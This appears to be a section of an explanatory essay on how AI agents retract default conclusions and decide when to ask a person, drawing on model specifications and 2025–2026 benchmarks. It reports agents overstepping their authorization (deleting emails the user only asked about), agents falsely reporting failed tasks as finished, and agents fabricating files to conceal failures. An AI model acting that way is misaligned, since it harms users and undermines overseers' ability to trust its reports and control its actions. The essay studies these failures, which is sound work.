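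An invoice agent would need the same protection and help. A colleague who says "don't pay this" may be disputing one delivery, reporting a wrong account number or announcing a new policy towards the supplier. It is safest for the agent to stop the payment at once and leave its rules unchanged until somebody explains the reason.

### The defaults that AI companies have written

Companies that build general-purpose AI models also have to decide when a model should stop and ask. OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both are written in ordinary language, but many of their provisions work as defaults with exceptions.

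OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new text with the old. Rules at the "root" level come only from the Model Spec itself. A user-level principle holds until the user explicitly overrides it, while a guideline is a weaker default that even implicit signs of what the user wants can override. In default logic terms, root-level rules mostly resemble the strict rules in *W*, and the other two levels are defaults that differ in what can block them.

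The provisions on asking mostly follow the act-first pattern. As Mowshowitz summarizes them, a model should check with the user if it expects that she might not endorse her own request on reflection, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of her eventual choice as a decision she has already made. An earlier version of the document (OpenAI, 2025) had models consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes agents that fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. In each case, the model proceeds unless it notices a reason to ask.

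The principle that a model should control and communicate side effects has moved from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly switch it off. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no functional difference. A separate root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Evidence that a situation is only a test would normally weaken the reasons for caution, but this rule prevents the model from being less careful on the basis of that evidence alone.

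The revision also adds a subsection on how memories and earlier conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that the model should not overgeneralize from this context or let it override the details of a request. This applies the specificity principle to learned habits, since a user's current request takes priority over her usual preferences.

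KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a new section on human oversight in OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to remain correctable, to make errors and risks visible, and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. This is the kind of rule needed in the off-switch example, because it does not depend on the model's estimate of whether the person is right. But the section describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI as saying that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

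Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution leaves more to Claude's judgment, although it includes a few absolute prohibitions and asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight. It says that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time, and it encourages Claude to find ways to ask without stopping all its work, or to keep its choices reversible. It says the moment before a potentially destructive action is when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

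That advice is more practical than a rule that depends on noticing an exception, because an agent can usually tell that it is about to transfer money or delete a file, even if it doesn't know that the supplier file is corrupt. A company could therefore let its invoice agent update a forecast without asking first, but require it to ask before sending a large payment. The harder cases are actions that are destructive only because an assumption has failed.

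### Tired and misled supervisors

Asking prevents a loss only if the person gives the right answer. Suppose she catches a share *h* of the frauds that the agent refers to her. Asking is worthwhile when *p* × *h* × 2,000 is more than 20, so the threshold for *p* rises from 1 percent to 1/*h* percent. If she catches half of the frauds, the threshold is 2 percent. If an invoice has a 15 percent chance of fraud, asking is still worth $20 as long as she catches more than one fraud in 15.

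However, *h* depends on how often the agent asks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The paper connects this to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system can do by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation.

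Suppose a colleague who gets 20 questions catches 90 percent of the frauds among them, while one who gets 1,000 catches 30 percent. On the past record, the first would stop 2.7 of the four frauds on average and the second 1.2, so asking about everything would be less safe as well as more expensive.

This is a better argument against asking indiscriminately than against deferring at all. Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating expert attention as scarce. An agent can have fixed limits within which it needs no approval, automated checks can handle whatever requires no judgment, and a reviewer can look at related actions together. They also suggest planting known errors, called *canaries*, to see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer approved 8 of 20 planted frauds, the company could estimate *h* at 60 percent and raise the threshold to about 1.7 percent. It would do better to give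 her a break or some help, because an agent that only followed the formula would consult a tired reviewer less and keep losing money.

Some people expect users to learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is far easier than following an agent as it carries out a plan of many steps. Their reply is convincing for agents that write software or manage long projects, but less so for a narrow question such as whether a supplier has changed banks, which a colleague can settle with one telephone call. One proposed remedy, tracking how long reviewers take and how often they disagree, is a form of workplace surveillance. Another is to design systems that make users rely less on AI, but early evidence suggests that users may dislike them.

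An attentive supervisor can still be wrong if the agent gives her poor information. People are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. The invoice agent should therefore show her the old and new account numbers and record her judgment before it reveals its estimate of 85 percent. She should call the supplier on the number in the signed contract, since a thief may answer the one on the invoice. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files, so someone should sometimes compare an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions.

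A wrong approval can do lasting damage if the agent learns from it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve fluent explanations, training counts those approvals as successes, and the agent learns to produce explanations that people approve without much thought. The problem is simpler in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, where one mistaken answer becomes a precedent for every similar case. An invoice agent could limit the damage by storing each approval in a truth maintenance system, along with the reviewer's name and the evidence she saw, so that it can withdraw the approval if that evidence proves false.

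## Whether language models retract conclusions and ask in time

Many AI agents now run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text. Nobody has built a logic of defaults or a cost threshold into these networks, so only testing can show whether they withdraw conclusions and ask for help when they should. Researchers have given models rules and exceptions in prompts, changed facts that agents had stored, and set tasks in which the agent should stop and ask. Most of the models they tested are older than the strongest public models of December 2026, so the failure rates may be out of date.

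### Retraction from stated premises

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 models about 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the Tweety and Nixon examples. One question was whether we can "defeasibly infer" that Mary is not an adult, given that adults have driving licences and Mary doesn't have one. Each pattern had 20 questions about familiar things and 20 about invented ones such as "zarpies". The researchers compared the models' yes-or-no answers with expert judgements from the literature.

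Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 96 percent on the patterns that experts agree about. Seven models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and three scored well below it. The models did well when a premise stated an exception outright. Given the premises that birds fly, Tweety is a bird and Tweety does not fly, they declined an average of 87 percent of the time to conclude that Tweety flies. All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier.

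Eighteen of the models scored above 75 percent when they answered directly. Prompting these 18 to reason step by step lowered their accuracy by 11 points on average. Without Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2, the average drop is under 6 points. Four of the 18 improved, including one version of GPT-4o that gained 17 points. Kirkpatrick and Sterken inspected wrong answers and found models treating "birds fly" as "all birds fly", or rejecting a reasonable conclusion because it was not certain.

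They also asked the models whether such conclusions follow deductively, and the correct answer is no. For the simplest pattern, the one about Tweety, the models accepted the default inference 81 percent of the time but correctly rejected the deductive one only 25 percent of the time. Models that did better on one version of the question tended to do worse on the other. Many may have read the rule as universal or tended to answer yes. Either would produce the right answer to the default question about Tweety, so a high score on that question is weak evidence of default reasoning.

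In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested whether models change their answers as information arrives. Their program generated 900 conversations about things with invented names such as "Atool", so that models could not rely on facts from training. Each conversation starts with rules and a hypothesis, then reveals one fact at a time. After each fact, the model states whether the hypothesis holds. In conversations about default rules, it also states whether the fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect.

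Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases where a model had just accepted the hypothesis. They compared its accuracy after a fact that confirmed the hypothesis with its accuracy after one that defeated it. The table shows the difference in percentage points for some of the nine models.

| Model | Default rules | Properties inherited from a class |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
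| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

Under default rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5 percent of the defeating facts. Sadhu and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias. But a model that always repeated its previous answer would be right after every confirming fact and wrong after every defeating one. The gap therefore shows that models fail to retract conclusions, but not that they prefer confirming evidence. Keeping the previous answer is useful when a new fact is irrelevant. In one set of conversations about classes, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1 percent of irrelevant facts, compared with 36 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

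Some models kept the hypothesis even after recognizing that a fact weakened it. GPT-5-mini labelled 95 percent of the defeating facts correctly but drew the right conclusion after only 20 percent of them. In a truth maintenance system, accepting a defeater automatically removes the conclusion, but nothing forces a language model's label and conclusion to agree. An invoice agent could pay an invoice even after writing that a changed account number weakens the case for paying.

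The labels also depended on the order of the questions. When models had to label the fact before stating whether the hypothesis held, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on defeating facts fell from 97 to 26 percent, and three of the other four models tested this way also did worse. The models therefore recognized defeaters less robustly than the original figures suggest.

Extended reasoning almost closed the gap for Qwen3-32B, so the harm Kirkpatrick and Sterken found from step-by-step prompting may not apply to models trained to reason at length. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and still had a gap of 67 points on default rules. The newest closed model in the study, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025.

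### Exceptions to exceptions

Real rules often have exceptions that have their own exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested eight models on 225 cases from immigration, insurance and an invented law about spacecraft crews. The invented law requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is always exempt.

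In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly. In the other seven, it rejected someone who qualified. Simpson and colleagues ran those seven cases ten more times each, and the model got all 70 attempts wrong. For example, it rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no licence, apparently because it tied the exemption for experience to age. A prompt that stressed the exemptions reduced the wrong rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrong approvals.

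By April, the model with the same name got 67 of the 68 cases right. GPT-5.4 missed two of the 58 insurance cases in March and none in April, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse on the spacecraft cases. On 20 harder insurance cases, four configurations of recent models scored between 90 and 100 percent. The best models of that spring could therefore handle most of these exceptions. The changes between March and April may matter more to a company, because nobody had announced a new version, so an invoice agent that passed a test of its exceptions in March would need another test in April.

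Simpson and colleagues work for the company that makes the rule engine they recommend as an alternative. The engine's output matched the expected answers in all 225 cases, but those answers came from the same formal rules that it runs. The perfect score therefore shows that the engine applies its rules consistently, but not that the rules represent the law correctly.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) uses problems closer to the graphs of arguments that Dung studied. A problem supplies premises, rules, conflicts between claims and preferences between arguments. The model may have to determine which claims stand, predict which ones change after an update, or add an argument that defeats a particular claim. The researchers tested 18 models on 1,440 problems, but did not test any Claude model or any of OpenAI's closed models. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4 percent and Gemini 3.1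 Pro solved 62.9 percent. No other model solved more than 45 percent.

Models often got most of an answer right. On problems about determining which claims stand, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90 out of 100 with partial credit, but its whole answer was correct only 34 percent of the time. Such near misses can be harmful in retraction. If an agent withdraws nine of the ten conclusions that a failed assumption supports, the one it keeps may authorize a payment.

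### Withdrawing what an agent has stored

When an assistant stores notes about a user over months, some of them go out of date without anyone saying so. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases of this kind. Each case hides an earlier and a later conversation among unrelated ones, in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In some cases both conversations concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one fact undermines another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. A truth maintenance system would find the affected belief by following recorded links, but nobody has recorded a link between the leg and the commute.

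The researchers tested each case with three requests. In the cycling example, they might ask directly whether the user still cycles to work, or ask for a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day" or a commuting plan for the week. Each cell in the table gives two percentages of good responses, the first for changes to the same fact and the second for changes that undermine a different fact.

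| System | Direct question | Request with a false assumption | Request for a plan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models without an added memory system, usually recognized an outdated fact when asked about it, but was much worse at rejecting a request that assumed the fact was still true. Requests at work often make such assumptions. If a colleague writes "pay Ames into its usual account" after the account has changed, an agent may send the money to the old account even if it could have answered a direct question about the account correctly.

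LightMem, a memory system added to GPT-4o-mini, retrieved the new evidence for about 78 percent of the requests with a false assumption but still failed on 99 percent of them, so finding the new information was not the main difficulty. While storing new information, it came across the outdated memory 60.5 percent of the time but classified only 3.3 percent of those memories as needing an update. The old and new notes therefore both stayed in memory, with nothing to show which one was current.

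Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMEM, settles such conflicts when information arrives. A language model extracts the changes from each new conversation and looks for stored facts they might affect, including facts in other categories. For each one, it decides whether to keep it, replace it, mark it as out of date or record that the current state is unknown. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score by 59 points, but it needs extra model calls for each conversation, and a designer has to prepare the categories in advance. The improvement was uneven, and the system still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at producing a suitable plan.

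In some test cases, an assistant might reasonably ask before it retracts anything. In one, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later mentions relentless dry heat and finding a bark scorpion in a boot. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could also be travelling.

### Experience that stops an agent from checking

An agent's record of past success can become misleading. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, gave agents simple tasks in a calendar, a task list and a mail program. After the agent completed one task, one detail of the service changed without warning. For example, the calendar renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests". It still accepted requests that used the old name, but stored the event without participants. The November 2026 study used six recent models, none of them a Claude, GPT or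 Gemini model.

| The agent's earlier experience | Success with incomplete documentation | Success with complete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| Still valid | 100% | 100% |
| Out of date | 23% | 26–49% |

Agents with outdated experience did much worse than agents with none, even though they could have found the current documentation with one search. When the documentation was complete, they also reported the task as finished in 347 of their 348 failures.

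Experienced agents failed because they rarely checked the documentation before acting. Agents without experience searched it in every run where it was the only source for the field names. Agents with experience searched before their first attempt in at most 6 percent of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 46 percent of the time after one earlier task and 26 percent after ten. In the terms of the previous section, experienced agents treated an old precedent as a reason to act, whereas novices had no precedent and so asked first.

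Telling the agents that the service had been updated raised success only from 46 to 50 percent. A standing instruction to read the documentation before writing lowered success to 29 percent. The agents obeyed it in 98 percent of the earlier tasks but in only 4 percent of the later ones. Placing the same instruction next to the request raised success to 99 percent, but only to 25 percent when the documentation did not contain the answer.

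The most dependable remedy was an instruction to read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch. Success rose to 91 percent with complete documentation and 69 percent without it. Agents needed 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, compared with about 3 for agents whose experience was still valid. The extra calls are worthwhile for a calendar, where a wrong entry is easy to correct. Reading back helps less with a bank transfer, because the money has already been sent when the agent checks the account number.

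### Beliefs that evidence can retire

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, describe an agent that stores what it learns as rules it can test. Each rule has the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y happens", and the system keeps the evidence for it. The language model itself does not change. The rules develop as follows:

1. When an outcome contradicts the system's prediction, or the agent needs to know something before it can decide, the system proposes one or more hypotheses.
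2. It tests them against later events or runs an experiment, after fixing which results would count for and against each hypothesis.
3. A hypothesis becomes a rule that can guide action only when it has support from enough separate episodes, objects and tests. The event that suggested it is never enough.
4. A counterexample narrows the rule. If too little support remains, the rule loses its influence but the evidence stays on record. If repeated counterexamples leave it with no support, the system retires it.

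This system combines a record of reasons with a way of choosing between adding an exception and dropping the rule. Wang and colleagues tested it in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, with two models that were no longer the strongest by December 2026. Learned rules raised its success rate from 43 to 66 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45 to 76 percent with GPT-5.4. The gains shrank to 11 and 22 points when the versions with and without learned rules could both look up past events. With GPT-5.4, the system beat WorldEvolver, a rival with the same access to past events, by only about 4 points.

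The system also coped with unannounced changes. In a series of 40 puzzles, the key that opened a door changed from blue to green after the 20th. In two versions that also had other unusual rules, the share of puzzles the agent solved rose after the change, from 62 to 95 percent in one and from 78 to 82 percent in the other. Without learned rules, it solved almost none of the puzzles.

The main drawback of experiments is that they use up actions the agent could have used for its task. Without them, though, the system did no better in these puzzles than it did with its initial beliefs. In ALFWorld, the learned rules more than made up for those actions by preventing repeated failures, and the agent needed fewer decisions and model calls overall. An invoice agent can experiment less freely, since it cannot pay a doubtful account to see who receives the money. Wang and colleagues expect experiments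 outside simulations to need explicit limits on risk or a person's approval.

### Deciding to escalate

An agent that doubts its conclusion still has to decide whether to involve a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, April 2026) compared how eight models, most of them small or old, make this decision. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking or a lender would approve a loan. They then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate to a human. Each prompt included a simple rule for making the prediction and stated how often that rule was right.

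The researchers estimated the stated accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases. The estimate was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, so two models from the same company would treat the same stated risk very differently. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100 percent, so they would usually escalate even when the stated accuracy was perfect. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold.

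DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. These estimates were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80 percent, close to its true accuracy of 78 percent, but in individual conditions they ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

The models did better when they knew how much worse a wrong action was than escalating and could reason before choosing. If a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75 percent likely to be right. The table shows how often two models made the correct choice.

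| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training on worked examples of the calculation raised Qwen3.5-9B's score to 100 percent, even on a kind of task it had not trained on, when the prompt supplied the probability of being right. Without that probability, the model made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84 percent. The training taught it to use a known probability, but an agent facing an altered supplier file must first detect that the probability has changed.

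### Acting on vague instructions

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on requests that leave something out. They took 69 tasks involved in running software systems, such as deleting old versions of code or undoing a release, and wrote each request in 32 ways. The requests varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect shared or live systems. The researchers ran five combinations of a model with the software that lets it act, such as Claude Code or Codex, and turned off the usual permission prompts. They compared the system's state before and after each run.

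When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs, depending on the combination. Most of the requests were deliberately vague, so these rates don't describe everyday work. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because requests referred to the target vaguely, as in "the old one". Signs that a mistake could do widespread damage hardly made them less willing to act, although an agent that weighed the consequences would need more certainty when the stakes are higher.

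When agents held back, some asked for clarification while others refused or postponed the task. Their choice depended partly on the surrounding software, so a company that changes the software should retest whether its agent asks for clarification.

An agent can also understand a request and still do more than the request allows. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (October 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks which emails she could delete and finds that the agent has already deleted some. They ran 286 tasks, based on 44 real incidents, with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment did not block the unauthorized action, and the agent could ask a simulated user questions.

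The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for one of GLM 5.3, though by December both models had stronger successors or rivals. The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) as at high effort (19.1 percent). Agents exceeded their authorization more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent). A company that tested its agent only against attackers would therefore miss many of these violations.

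Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for those that did not. Asking may not have caused the difference, because a cautious model might both ask more and overstep less. An agent that asks can also still overstep, by asking about one action and then taking another that nobody approved.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in the weights

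In most of these tests, the model can read both the rule and its exception, but a generalization from training exists only in the network's weights. A model might reason correctly from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a penguin" and still rely on a learned habit after the conditions for it have changed.

Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on freshly generated formal argument problems, and its success on new ones rose from 20.4 to 53.3 percent. It gained only 1.1 and 1.4 points on two other tests that state their rules and exceptions explicitly, although it had started above 92 percent on both. It did not improve on Belief-R, which tests whether a model revises an earlier conclusion in light of new evidence, and it almost never made the required revisions before or after training. The experiment covers one model and one training run, but it is a reason not to assume that skill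 with formal arguments becomes a general habit of retraction.

Two of the other studies include examples of assumptions that probably came from training. When Xu and colleagues' documentation did not explain how a service numbered the months, agents without experience assumed that January was month 1. They succeeded in every run where this was true, but in only 40 percent of runs where the service counted from 0. In one of Wang and colleagues' household tasks, the model without learned rules predicted that it could cool a mug while standing across the kitchen from the fridge. The game reported that nothing had happened, but the model never recovered and ran out of moves. With a learned rule that it had to go to the open fridge first, the model finished the task in ten decisions.

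A more direct test would repeat the CoinRun study with a language model in place of the small game-playing network. Researchers could train the invoice agent on the 1,000 past invoices without stating the rule, then change the supplier file and measure how long the agent kept paying.

An explicit store of beliefs would help only if the agent could record in it the assumption that fails and then encounter evidence against that assumption. EvoBelief can start revising when an outcome contradicts a prediction, as when the mug stayed warm. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the calendar accepted the outdated request and reported success, so an agent that waited for a failed prediction would have seen nothing wrong until it read the event back.
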